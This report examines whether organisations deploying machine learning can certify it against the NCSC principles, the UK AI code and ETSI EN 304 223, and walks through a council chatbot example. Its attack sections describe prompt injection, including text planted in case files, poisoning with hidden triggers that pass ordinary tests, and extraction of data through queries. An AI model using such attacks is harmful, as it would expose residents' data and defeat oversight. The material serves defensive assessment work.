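# Can organisations that deploy machine learning certify it against security codes of practice?

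## What a security certificate claims and who can issue one

A security certificate is a written statement by an independent body that a product, an organisation's way of working or a person meets a stated set of security requirements. Buyers rely on certificates when they cannot inspect for themselves what they are buying. Certification has long been used in information technology and is now reaching machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers find patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, has published principles for securing machine learning systems. In December 2025 the standards body ETSI published a European standard on the same subject, EN 304 223.

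A code of practice is a published set of expected behaviours, usually voluntary, that groups numbered clauses, called provisions, under broad principles. Many organisations that want to show they follow one did not build the AI they use. For example, a council might buy a chatbot for its residents, or a bank might add a fraud detector to its payment system, and the staff who run it may have no training in attacks on machine learning. Whether proof from such an organisation means anything depends first on what kind of proof it is.

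The buyer or the board wants assurance, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as "grounds for justified confidence" that a security claim has been or will be achieved. For an AI system, the claim is that it resists the attacks it is meant to resist. A certificate is one possible ground for that confidence, and may be strong or very weak.

### From a principle to a statement of conformity

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. Once the requirements are stated, an assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, a reviewer decides whether the evidence is enough, and a body issues a statement of conformity. Buyers tend to miss ISO/IEC's caution that the assurance in that statement is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

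ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) shows how a broad principle can lead to something an assessor can check. The sixth of its thirteen principles, "Secure the infrastructure", is too general to test a system against. Under it, ETSI lists provisions, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. One provision requires developers and deploying organisations (ETSI calls the latter System Operators) to publish a "clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy", which is a notice telling outsiders how to report a security flaw. An assessor can use the notice as evidence and judge whether an outsider could follow it, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check.

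Under the second principle, ETSI requires the same organisations to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The provision again uses "shall", but it doesn't specify which attacks count, how much the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets or what rate of failure is tolerable, so the assessor has to decide. One assessor may accept a design document that lists the defences, while another may commission weeks of attempted attacks, and both can conclude that the system conforms.

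The NCSC met this difficulty in its own work on technology products. In *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, Duncan A, the centre's technical director for assurance, conceded that its published principles "aren't precise enough" to be the starting point for a repeatable assessment. The centre responded by breaking principles down into claims that evidence can support. NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025), which covers internet-connected products in general, divides the principle about vulnerability disclosure into two claims. The first is that the vendor has published a policy and process, and the second is that the process explains how to report a flaw confidentially. Evidence can come from documents, interviews or an audit of test plans and results. If a vendor cannot support a claim, the assessor records a risk against the principle,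 and the customer has to manage that risk.

A statement of evidence and risk gives a more honest picture than a pass mark, but it is harder to interpret. Once an approved facility has validated the evidence, the NCSC issues a certificate. According to Duncan A, this confirms that the evidence and the risk statement came from the proper process. A hurried procurement officer could easily mistake it for a verdict on the product. *Assurance by Principle* (2024), from RISCS, a UK research institute that studies the human side of security, recommends that the NCSC test whether customers understand the reports and weigh the evidence sensibly.

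More precise wording solves only part of the problem. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, contrast document format standards, which a file either meets or does not, with safety and security standards. Nobody can directly measure how much a piece of software contributes to security, so security standards require indirect evidence about the software and how it was made, and the reader must infer security from that. Graydon and Kelly wrote out this inference for the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and found 121 issues. Some were vague wording, and others were failures to require evidence that would have substantially raised confidence. The count comes from their critical reading of the text and does not measure how many certified products were insecure. It does show that conformance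 and security are separate claims, and that a claim of security needs its own argument.

### Who makes the statement

ISO/IEC distinguish assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. The first party is the organisation that provides the object or is itself the object, and its statement of conformity is called a declaration (informally, a self-declaration). A second party is a purchaser, or a body acting for users, such as a central procurement agency. ISO/IEC have no special term for a second party's statement. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. Its statement about a product, process, organisation or person is called a certification. A table in Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches* accordingly lists certification as "N/A" for manufacturers and buyers.

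ISO/IEC class an internal audit as first-party even if a consultant carries it out on the organisation's behalf and under its control, so hiring an outsider does not always make an assessment independent.

"Certified by the deploying organisation" can therefore mean two things. A hospital might check its own chatbot against EN 304 223 and sign a statement that it meets every requirement, which is a self-declaration even if the document is titled "certificate". Or the hospital might hire an independent body to examine the chatbot and issue the certificate. Staff may say "we are certified" in either case, but only in the second could an outside body have refused to certify the chatbot.

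The hospital is also both a second party, as a customer of the company that supplied the language model, and the first party for its own finished service. ETSI requires an organisation that works with an external provider to carry out due diligence, and recommends that it ensure the provider follows the standard. The hospital can include a supplier's certificate in its file as evidence, but the certificate cannot cover what the hospital added afterwards, such as its own documents, its instructions to the model and the access it gave the chatbot to other systems.

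Self-declaration is a normal and often sensible arrangement. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, write that it generally suits cases where a false or mistaken declaration would do little harm, or where there are suitable penalties or ways to take non-conforming products off the market. Under the EU's AI Act, even providers of high-risk systems in fields such as education, employment and law enforcement assess themselves through internal control, with no outside body involved (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). The Act is binding law, but a voluntary code has no penalties of its own, so an organisation that declares conformity to one risks little beyond its reputation unless a contract or a regulator attaches consequences.

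A certifier needs to be competent as well as independent, and accreditation is meant to provide evidence of competence. ISO/IEC define accreditation as a third-party statement that a certifier, laboratory or inspection body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. The accreditor assesses the certifier, not the hospital's chatbot. The chain of accreditation has to end somewhere, and Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest their own conformity to the standard that governs them, though in many cases they also assess one another.

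### What the certificate covers

Independent bodies issue certificates with similar names for products, management systems and people. A product certificate covers a particular product, and the body that issues it works under ISO/IEC 17065. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs some part of its business. For information security the usual standard is ISO/IEC 27001, and auditors check documented policies and whether staff follow them. A personnel certificate covers what an individual knows and can do. According to *What is certification?* (2021) from IAF, the former international forum of accreditation bodies, people most often associate certification with management systems.

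The hospital could hold a management-system certificate, and its security manager a personal one, even if a member of the public can still talk the chatbot into revealing patient records. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, write that accreditation for management systems alone does not make a certifier competent to assess technical systems. They also consider a one-time inspection of a system that keeps learning, or whose workings nobody can readily interpret, inconclusive unless the assessor also examines how the organisation deals with changes and unforeseen events. They conclude that the assessor has to look at both the technical system and how the organisation manages it.

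Each kind of statement is limited by its scope, which is the product, version, configuration or process it covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard that deals only with the safety of a coffee pot's cord. It cannot support a claim that the pot is electrically safe, because it leaves out the heating element. Similarly, a standard applied to a chatbot might cover the web server but leave out the language model, or the documents from which the model draws its answers.

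A certificate's scope is also limited in time. ISO/IEC use "surveillance" for the repeated checks that keep a statement valid, and they provide for suspension and withdrawal when the object stops meeting the requirements. This arrangement is harder to apply to AI systems because developers retrain and update them so often. In a notice about a newer specification for continuous assessment, ETSI (2026) said that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for such systems. A certificate for the March version of a model gives weak grounds for confidence in the June version unless somebody has checked what changed.

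### How far a certificate should change a buyer's mind

A certificate can be nearly worthless even with a clear scope and a competent certifier. It is meaningful when insecure systems are much less likely to obtain it than secure ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to quantify this. All the numbers here are invented, and the calculation simplifies security to a yes-or-no property.

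Suppose that half of all systems are secure, and that a scheme passes 95% of the secure ones and 80% of the insecure ones. The chance that a certified system is secure is then

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 54%.

The certificate raises the buyer's estimate that the system is secure from 50% to 54%. If the scheme passed only 20% of insecure systems, the estimate would rise to about 83%. Raising the pass rate for secure systems has much less effect. Even if the lenient scheme passed every secure system, a certificate would raise the estimate only to 56%.

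The share of systems that are secure before certification also matters, as does whether rejected applicants can try again. If an applicant can approach three certifiers in turn, and each independently passes 20% of insecure systems, about 49% of insecure systems will get a certificate.

| Invented scheme | Insecure systems that pass | Chance a certified system is secure, if half of all systems are | The same, if one in ten is |
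|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 54% | 12% |
| Strict | 20% | 83% | 35% |
| Strict, with three attempts | 49% | 67% | 19% |

A refusal is also evidence about a system's security. Under the lenient scheme, a system that fails has only a 20% chance of being secure, which changes the estimate much more than a pass does. But applicants have no reason to publish their refusals.

The most important figure for a certification scheme is the number of insecure systems that pass, and it is also the hardest to get. Any scheme can count its applicants and passes, but to find out how many of those passes are insecure, somebody has to submit systems with known flaws or attack certified systems to look for flaws.

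### Attacks that ordinary testing does not settle

The attacks that the codes name give a particular reason to expect a high pass rate among insecure machine learning systems. NCSC's *Machine learning principles* sorts these attacks into three groups. Evasion attacks use an input designed to make the system fail. They include adversarial examples, such as a picture that the model mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice, and prompt injection, in which a language model treats text from an untrusted source, such as an incoming email, as an instruction. Poisoning attacks plant malicious material in the training data, to make the model worse in general or to make it misbehave on a particular input. Privacy attacks query the model to extract something confidential, either a working copy of the model or information about its training data.

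Ordinary software testing checks that a program behaves correctly on a chosen set of inputs. If a system handles 3,000 inputs drawn at random from normal use without an error, testers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs of that kind. This helps them estimate the risk of accidental failure, but an attacker will search for the rare input that fails. When testers find an ordinary bug, a programmer can usually trace it to some lines of code, correct them and run the test again. A trained model has no such lines, and retraining it to resist one attack input may leave it vulnerable to similar ones.

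Poisoning defeats this kind of test more completely. A model with a hidden trigger can behave like a clean one on every input that lacks the trigger, so both pass equally often, and by the arithmetic above a certificate based on that test would leave the buyer at exactly 50%. ETSI come close to acknowledging this when they require developers who train on public data to document its source and use, because poisoned data is likely to be discovered after training "(if at all)". An assessor can verify that the record exists, and it helps the developer trace a poisoning reported later, but it does not show that the data were clean.

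Extraction raises another difficulty because each query may be one that an honest user could send. The leak can come from many answers combined, so a tester who checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

Specialists can test for all of these attacks, and a system that has survived a serious attempt deserves more confidence than one that nobody has attacked. But the defences are weaker than those for conventional software. The NCSC writes of "significant limitations" in existing methods and warns that no one can guarantee complete security. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* reports on a later paper from the centre, which says that weaknesses specific to machine learning often need dedicated countermeasures that are not yet mature or in wide use. The NCSC also states that its principles are not a "comprehensive assurance framework"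 for grading a system and contain no checklist. ETSI's EN 304 223 does contain requirements that an assessor can check, but ETSI asks developers and deploying organisations to recognise that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after they have applied the controls. An organisation can therefore meet EN 304 223 in good faith and still run a system that one of these attacks would defeat.

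## The UK's machine learning security guidance and how it became a European standard

EN 304 223 began as NCSC advice for people who build and run machine learning systems. The UK government reworked the advice into a voluntary code, which ETSI then adopted as a European standard. Along the way, suggestions became "shall" clauses, but the method for checking compliance developed more slowly, which limits what a certificate against the standard can prove.

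### Advice without a checklist

The NCSC published the first version of its guidance, *Principles for the security of machine learning*, in August 2022. It contained sixteen principles, arranged by stage of a system's life from the decision to build it to its retirement. The NCSC developed them by "red teaming" a generic machine learning workflow, working through the steps as an attacker would. It wanted advice that would apply to any kind of data or algorithm. Each principle came with a reason, some goals and suggestions for meeting them.

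The NCSC told each organisation to assess the risk and consequences of a compromise and to choose defences in proportion. It expected "suitably qualified and experienced staff" to make these judgements. It could hardly have set stricter requirements, because many of the defences that researchers had proposed were imperfect or untried outside the laboratory.

In the revised edition of May 2024, the NCSC grouped fifteen principles into five parts: secure design, development, deployment, operation and end of life. In both editions, the NCSC warns that the principles are neither an assurance framework nor a checklist, and this is literally true. For example, two organisations might follow the advice to ask what would happen if their model's error rate suddenly rose. A bank with a fraud detector might add fixed rules to catch payments that the model misses, while a library that recommends books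 might decide to do nothing. Both would have applied the principle, so an assessor would have no grounds for failing either of them.

Between the two editions, in November 2023, the NCSC and its US counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The guidelines were for providers of AI systems, including those who build on other companies' tools, and 19 international partners endorsed them. The endorsements gave the British advice international standing, and ETSI cites the guidelines at the head of seven of the thirteen principles in EN 304 223.

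### The consultation of 2024

On 15 May 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened a public consultation on a plan to create a voluntary code of practice for the UK and then a global standard based on it. The draft code had twelve principles, some with the same headings as the NCSC's, such as "Model the threats to your system". It had no principle on the end of a system's life, which the NCSC had covered since 2022. DSIT added one after respondents asked for it.

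DSIT received 123 responses, according to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). About two thirds came from organisations, some of them trade bodies representing many members. Of the 116 who answered the question about the two-part plan, 80% agreed with it and 11% disagreed. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. It is hard to object to a principle such as "Secure your supply chain", so this support is weak evidence that the provisions under each principle would work.

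Support was much weaker when DSIT asked whether the draft's actions gave organisations enough detail to improve the security of their AI systems. Of 107 respondents, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT called the 45% "a majority", though it was less than half. Among the 48 respondents who said yes and added a comment, the most common theme was a need for more detail, including sub-provisions and guidance on implementation. This was also the most common request from those who said no and explained why.

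DSIT nevertheless added only a few sub-provisions, such as a recommendation that organisations encourage staff to report security risks. Its first reason for not adding more was that respondents supported the current level of detail, but these numbers are weak evidence of that. Its second reason, that it did not want to make the code prescriptive, is stronger. Attacks on AI change quickly, so a code that names today's tests may soon direct organisations to the wrong ones. For the same reason, DSIT removed the fixed time periods from the training requirements and deleted one provision so that the code would stay relevant as the technology changed. As a result, assessors have no set interval against which to check how often an organisation reviews its training.

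The extra detail went into a separate implementation guide, which describes steps that an organisation could take under each provision. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, wrote it for DSIT, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft, according to *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), DSIT's web page for both documents. The guide helps small firms that do not know where to start, but it is much less useful to buyers because a supplier can choose other steps and still claim to follow the code.

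### The testing clause and the request for certification

DSIT's most important cut for certification was to the principle on testing. The draft had one provision with three sub-provisions. Some respondents found these too prescriptive, and DSIT also considered the lack of an agreed international framework for red teaming, in which specialists attack a system on its owner's behalf. It reduced the four clauses to two. The first requires deploying organisations to test a system before using it, with support from the developer. The second recommends that deploying organisations and developers use independent security testers with relevant skills.

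DSIT described the outcome as a need for "security testing", but the word "security" appears only in the recommendation below the first clause, not in the clause itself. A deploying organisation that checked whether its chatbot answered common questions correctly could argue, on the wording alone, that it had met the requirement. The lack of an agreed framework was a fair reason for not prescribing one method, but DSIT could still have required organisations to record which attacks their testers tried, how many attempts they made and what succeeded. A buyer could have used that record to judge the test, even without agreement on the best way to run it.

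The criticism is known mainly from DSIT's summary, which groups comments into broad themes. The most persistent complaint was vagueness. Other complaints concerned duplication, with some respondents saying that a new standard was unnecessary or that the number of government security codes was confusing. DSIT intended its codes to be modular, so that a software company using AI would apply both the software code and the AI code. It replied that it would keep working with other standards bodies, and that it preferred ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, participants in a discussion of the finished code raised the same concern, stressing the need to harmonise it with NIST's framework for managing AI risk and with ETSI's work.

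Another complaint was that organisations lacked people who could do the work. DSIT responded with the guide, support for existing training programmes and a study of the AI security services on sale in the UK, which found a significant number that corresponded to parts of the code. This finding does not show whether deploying organisations can afford the services or judge their quality. Of 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected financial implications, though very few supplied figures.

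Some respondents wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once. A smaller group asked for a certification scheme to prove adherence to the code. DSIT listed that request among the themes that fewer than 15% of respondents had raised, and neither accepted nor refused it. It said only that it was continuing discussions with the assurance and certification sector to encourage the sector to contribute to the future standard. In the same response, DSIT listed as a benefit of the code that organisations could stand out from competitors by demonstrating compliance with a set of security requirements, although no one had yet settled how customers could verify that compliance.

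### Thirteen principles, five phases and five roles

DSIT published the final code on 31 January 2025, and ETSI later adopted its structure. The code has five phases (secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life) and thirteen principles, which contain 72 provisions. In the table below, a provision counts as a requirement if it contains "shall" anywhere, even if it also makes a recommendation.

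| Phase | Principle in EN 304 223 (shortened) | Requirements | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as functionality | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
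| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Conduct testing and evaluation | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
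| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |
| | Total | 49 | 23 |

The provisions assign duties to roles, and one organisation can hold several. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators are the organisations that deploy it, either in their own infrastructure or for others under contract. Data Custodians control permissions and the integrity of the data. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and affected entities are people and technologies that it affects less directly. The provisions for these last two groups are mainly about informing and protecting them. DSIT called Data Custodians "data controllers" until respondents pointed out that the term already has a meaning in data protection law.

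DSIT added the word "adapt" to the definition of a developer to reflect the market in open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. An organisation that deploys a model can therefore also count as a Developer. A hospital that only uses a supplier's chatbot is clearly a System Operator. If its staff retrain the model on hospital records, the hospital is a Developer too, and must document the training data and keep a separate environment for retraining. Many hospitals will fall between these cases, for instance by writing instructions for the chatbot and connecting it to their own documents. The definition does not make clear where adapting begins, so an organisation must decide which requirements apply to it before declaring conformity to the code.

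### What changed when advice became "shall"

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "shall" and "should" as ETSI does. The code is voluntary, but an organisation that says it follows it should at least meet every "shall". The code addresses organisations in a supply chain and numbers their duties, so a council can write into a contract that its supplier must meet provision 6.5, on incident and recovery plans, and can complain if the supplier has no plan. The NCSC's principles never offered buyers this. Their 2022 edition instead directed ML practitioners, senior managers and IT security staff to the parts most relevant to each.

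The rewriting also shifted the focus from what people understand to what an organisation does. One of the NCSC's goals is that developers and data scientists are familiar with the weaknesses of machine learning. The corresponding requirement is that the organisation's training programme includes AI security content tailored to staff roles. An assessor can check a training programme far more easily than staff's understanding of the attacks, but the programme is weaker evidence of security.

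Several provisions come in pairs, with the paperwork or preparation required and the more demanding step only recommended:

- Deploying organisations shall log system and user actions. They should analyse the logs to detect anomalies and security breaches.
- They shall adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems. They should ensure that they can restore a known good state.
- Developers and deploying organisations shall analyse threats to their systems. The analysis should address attacks such as data poisoning and the recovery of training data from a model's answers.

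An organisation could therefore meet every requirement on logging with logs that nobody reads. The table shows the same tendency more broadly, with requirements making up four of the 15 provisions in the principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring, and 45 of the 57 in the other ten principles. Testing and monitoring are how an organisation would find out that an attack works, so a certificate limited to the "shall" clauses would give buyers the least evidence where they need it most.

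There are reasons for some of these choices. Continuous monitoring costs money, and a small charity with a simple chatbot may not need it. In response to feedback, DSIT changed the clause on restoring a known good state from "shall" to "should". It changed other clauses from "should" to "shall", including the one that requires deploying organisations to explain a system's limitations to users. DSIT also reported making the provision on continuous monitoring and review of infrastructure a "shall", but that change seems to have been left out of the published text. The code published on the same day uses "should", as does the European standard.

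Both editions of the NCSC's principles include "Minimise an adversary's knowledge", which warns that publishing details about a model's design, performance or training data can help an attacker. Little of this idea remains in the code, and none of its thirteen principles covers it in full. The code leans towards openness. If a deploying organisation uses a poorly documented or poorly secured component, it must justify the choice in writing and share that document with end-users. For a public chatbot, the end-users include anyone who might want to attack it. Customers have a good claim to know about such a weakness, but the code does not explain how to tell them without also telling attackers.

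### From UK code to European standard

In April 2025, less than three months after DSIT published the code, ETSI issued the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI (2025) advertised the provisions as "72 trackable principles". Cadzow (2025), the chair of the responsible committee, traced the specification to the UK consultation in slides for a workshop that May. ETSI also adopted the implementation guide, publishing it as *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

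To become a European Standard (EN), the text had to go through a formal approval procedure, which ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. According to ETSI, national standards bodies from more than 30 European countries gathered comments from industry, government and academia. Once the text was approved as EN 304 223, those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

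The procedure changed the requirements very little. All 72 provisions of the UK code appear in EN 304 223 in the same order, each with the same choice of "shall" or "should". ETSI widened the definition of a System Operator to include organisations responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance, and explained how its roles correspond to those in the EU's AI Act. The definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a leftover from the British text. European approval gave the provisions wider recognition but did not make the vague ones easier to check, and the 32% who had asked DSIT for more detail would find the same wording in the standard.

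Mueck (2026), who chairs ETSI's board, defends the current standard in *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*, arguing that customers no longer have to trust a vaguely documented proprietary product, because with compliance "one can be sure" that its maker has taken key design principles into account. This is reasonable to hope if someone competent has checked. A supplier's own claim of compliance does not provide that certainty, and EN 304 223 does not require anyone else to examine the claim.

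### Legal standing in the EU and the UK

ETSI presents the standard, EN 304 223, as aligned with the AI Act. This does not by itself mean that a conforming system satisfies the law, though a buyer could easily think so. Mueck explains that harmonised standards, which are written to support EU legislation, give a "presumption of conformity" once the EU lists them in its Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Mueck distinguishes harmonised standards from ETSI's work for global use, and gives EN 304 223 as an example of the global work. The catalogue of Estonia's national standards body lists no directives or regulations associated with EN 304 223, and the standard itself cites the AI Act only for information.

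EN 304 223 therefore appears to create no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A company that meets all 49 requirements may have useful evidence for its files, but it must show separately that it meets the Act.

The code remains voluntary in the UK. DSIT promised to update the code and the guide to mirror ETSI's versions, and in January 2026 the trade association techUK expected this to happen soon (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026). In May 2026 DSIT's page for the code still showed no change since 31 January 2025. The delay has little practical effect because the provisions already match.

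The government that wrote the code and promised to update it left office in 2026. GOV.UK now labels a related policy paper, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". That label does not withdraw the paper, and the code was never law that a new government would have to repeal. But the 2025 response is evidence of what the previous government intended, and it is unclear whether its successor intends to update the code or support certification against it.

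### The missing method of assessment

ETSI planned a companion specification, TS 104 216, on assessing conformance to EN 304 223. The introduction to EN 304 223 refers readers to it for guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the provisions, but according to techUK, ETSI was still developing TS 104 216 in January 2026. It is unclear whether ETSI has published it since. EN 304 223 was therefore in force in at least one country, Estonia, before the method for assessing conformity to it was ready.

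In the same month, ETSI announced TS 104 008, a specification for continuous assessment. It sets out a general method that covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security, and supports the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a system reaches the market. TS 104 216 is narrower and explains what would count as meeting each provision of EN 304 223.

Much depends on how specific TS 104 216 turns out to be. It could name the attacks that a system must withstand and the number of attempts that a tester should make, or it could only list the documents that an assessor should ask to see. Either way, ETSI classes it as an informative reference, so an organisation will be able to declare conformity to EN 304 223 without using it, unless a customer or certification scheme requires it. The catalogues of attacks that ETSI cites beside the principles are also informative.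 EN 304 223 has no normative references, meaning documents that users must apply in order to conform.

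## A worked example of a public body checking its chatbot against EN 304 223

There is no finished method for assessing conformity to EN 304 223, so an organisation that wants to declare conformity has to decide for itself what counts as evidence. An invented example illustrates the work involved.

A district council has an IT team of six, none of whom has training in attacks on machine learning. The council buys access to a large language model through an API, which lets its software send text to the supplier's computers and get a reply. The council never holds a copy of the model. The team uses the model in an enquiry service on the council's website, where residents log in and ask about a planning application, a housing claim or a tax bill. The service searches the council's case files, which contain medical letters, bank details and objections from neighbours. It sends the relevant extracts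 to the model with the question and returns the model's answer. The council now wants to tell residents that the service conforms to EN 304 223.

### Operator, developer or both

Under ETSI's implementation guide, the invented council appears to be both the Developer and the System Operator of its enquiry service, even though it did not make the model. One of the guide's chatbot scenarios is a local council that "develops and uses" a chatbot for planning applications, built on an outside company's model.

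The choice of role affects what the council has to test. The testing clause for System Operators does not mention security, but the one for Developers is stricter. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires that whatever Developers release to end-users has been tested "as part of a security assessment process". A council that accepted both roles therefore could not sign a declaration if it had checked only that the service quotes the right planning fees. EN 304 223 does not require an organisation to state which roles it has claimed, so anyone who relies on a declaration should ask which roles it covers. The rest of the example assumes that the council accepts both.

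### Ten requirements, sorted by the evidence for them

All ten provisions in the table below are "shall" clauses. The judgements in the last column are based on the wording of each provision, not on a trial.

| Kind of evidence | Provision | What would satisfy it | Who holds it | Would two assessors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by looking | 5.2.2-4: publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | The web page, and a reply to a test message | Council | Yes |
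| Checked by looking | 5.2.1-1: keep an inventory of assets and their connections | The inventory, compared with what is running | Council | Mostly |
| Checked by looking | 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | Logs for a day that the assessor picks | Council | Mostly |
| Depends on the supplier | 5.2.5-2: test before deployment, with support from Developers | Test plan, results and the supplier's contribution | Council and supplier | Yes on the testing, no on the support |
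| Depends on the supplier | 5.2.4-2: document public training data | Records of where the data came from and how the model uses them | Supplier | Possibly neither could see the records |
| Depends on the supplier | 5.1.2-7: carry out due diligence on an external provider | Questions, answers and contract terms | Council, relying on the supplier | Yes on the paperwork |
| Result without a threshold | 5.1.2-2: withstand adversarial attacks | Analysis of threats, list of defences, results of attempted attacks | Council | No |
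| Result without a threshold | 5.2.1-4: protect sensitive data against unauthorised access | Access settings, encryption, attempts to extract data | Council | No |
| Council sets the bar | 5.1.3-1.3: apply controls in line with risk tolerance | Risk register and a signed statement of tolerance | Council | Yes |
| Council sets the bar | 5.1.2-6: grant the system only the permissions it needs | List of permissions, with a reason and a risk assessment for each | Council | Yes on the list, often no on the need |

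An assessor with no knowledge of machine learning could check the first three in a day or two. The inventory takes the most work because ETSI wants it to cover the connections between assets. The council has to list the model, the search index over the case files, the team's instructions for the model and every system that these can reach. Assessors might disagree about whether the list is complete, for instance if the team forgot a copy of the index left over from the pilot. ETSI requires the logs to support incident investigations, among other purposes, so assessors can judge them against that. If the logs recorded each question but not which files the service fetched, the council could not find out whose data had leaked.

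### Evidence that the supplier holds

The company that trained the model must document its training data, but ETSI only recommends that developers pass their documentation on to operators, so the company could keep perfect records without sharing them. The council can mark the provision "not applicable" because it did not train the model, or "met" on the supplier's word. Either way, it has no evidence about whether someone poisoned the data, and a declaration that it meets every applicable requirement would not reveal this.

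The testing provision has a similar weakness. ETSI does not define "support", which could mean an engineer who works through the results with the council or a link to a help page. An assessor could also count help that the council's own chatbot builder gave its operations staff, since the council is a Developer too. The standard only recommends ("should") using independent testers and sharing developers' test findings, so the six generalists could test the service themselves, find nothing and still meet the requirement.

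The council is responsible for due diligence, but the result depends on what the supplier chooses to answer. ETSI advises chatbot operators to ask their model and cloud providers for evidence of compliance with the same provisions. A provider can answer with a self-declaration, and the council's declaration then rests partly on one that nobody outside the provider has checked. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), an article in its own magazine, credits the standard with "robust assurance across the AI supply chain". That would be true if the provider's evidence included tests that the council could read. A chain of declarations records who has made a promise, which is useful when something goes wrong, but it is weak evidence that the model resists attack.

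### Requirements without a pass mark

An assessor who took "withstand adversarial AI attacks" literally would have to fail the service after one successful attack, and few systems built on language models could pass. A more lenient assessor could point to the words "designed and implemented to withstand" and accept a sensible design. The council could make its claim more useful by writing its own threshold into the declaration, with enough detail for readers to judge the test themselves. It might state that outside testers with an ordinary resident's account spent five days trying to obtain another resident's file, and report how many attempts they made and what they got.

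Provision 5.2.1-4, on sensitive data, looks more like ordinary IT security, and the council may think it already complies. ETSI's first suggested measure is encryption, including of stored chat logs. This protects the data from a thief who copies the disk. But the enquiry service has to read the case files to answer questions, so an attacker who manipulates the model could get at them through the service's own access. One assessor might check only the encryption settings, while another might ask for an attempt to extract a file.

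### Requirements that the council measures against itself

Two assessors would probably agree on whether the council meets provision 5.1.3-1.3, but their agreement would be weak evidence that the chatbot is secure. ETSI requires operators to choose controls by weighing considerations that include cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". The council writes its own statement of risk tolerance, and the assessor only checks whether the council followed it. Another council with an identical service and a higher tolerance could leave out half the controls and still conform.

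ETSI's guide proposes a scoring system for such decisions. In its example, indirect prompt injection, the kind hidden in documents, rates "High" for a chatbot used in recruitment and "Low" for one that summarises internal documents. The invented council could easily choose "Low" by mistake, because its case files sit on its own servers. But residents, builders and neighbours wrote many of the documents in those files, and any of them could plant text for the model to find. Someone trained in these attacks would probably notice this, but a compliance officer filling in a risk register might not.

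Provision 5.1.2-6 allows the service only the permissions "required for functionality", and the council decides what the functions are. If the service must answer questions about any case, it needs access to every file. If residents can ask only about their own cases, it needs only the logged-in resident's files, and ordinary access control enforces that limit whatever the model does. A planted letter could still distort the answer its target receives, but the narrower design prevents the worst outcome, in which one resident extracts many others' files. A generalist can check this by logging in as one resident and confirming that the service cannot open another's file. For a small team, choosing a narrow function may do more for security than any other step on the list, although EN 304 223 would accept a broad one if the council had assessed the risk.

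### How far the implementation guide closes the gaps

The guide helps most where the evidence was already easy to check. For the inventory, ETSI lists what a chatbot operator should record, including each customised version, the datasets, the software libraries, the APIs and the components that retrieve documents. Two assessors with that list would disagree less. For permissions, ETSI suggests listing every connection and asking a security specialist what harm each could cause. The council can follow this advice by hiring a specialist for a day.

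ETSI tells organisations to meet the requirement to withstand attacks by analysing the threats, picking standard defences such as checks on user input, and linking each documented defence to test cases that verify it. This improves on the provision alone, because an assessor can ask for the test cases and look for defences that have none. ETSI doesn't say how many cases are enough or what share of attacks may succeed. Its guidance on permissions, by contrast, asks for a risk assessment that covers "all possible model states", which nobody can do for a large language model.

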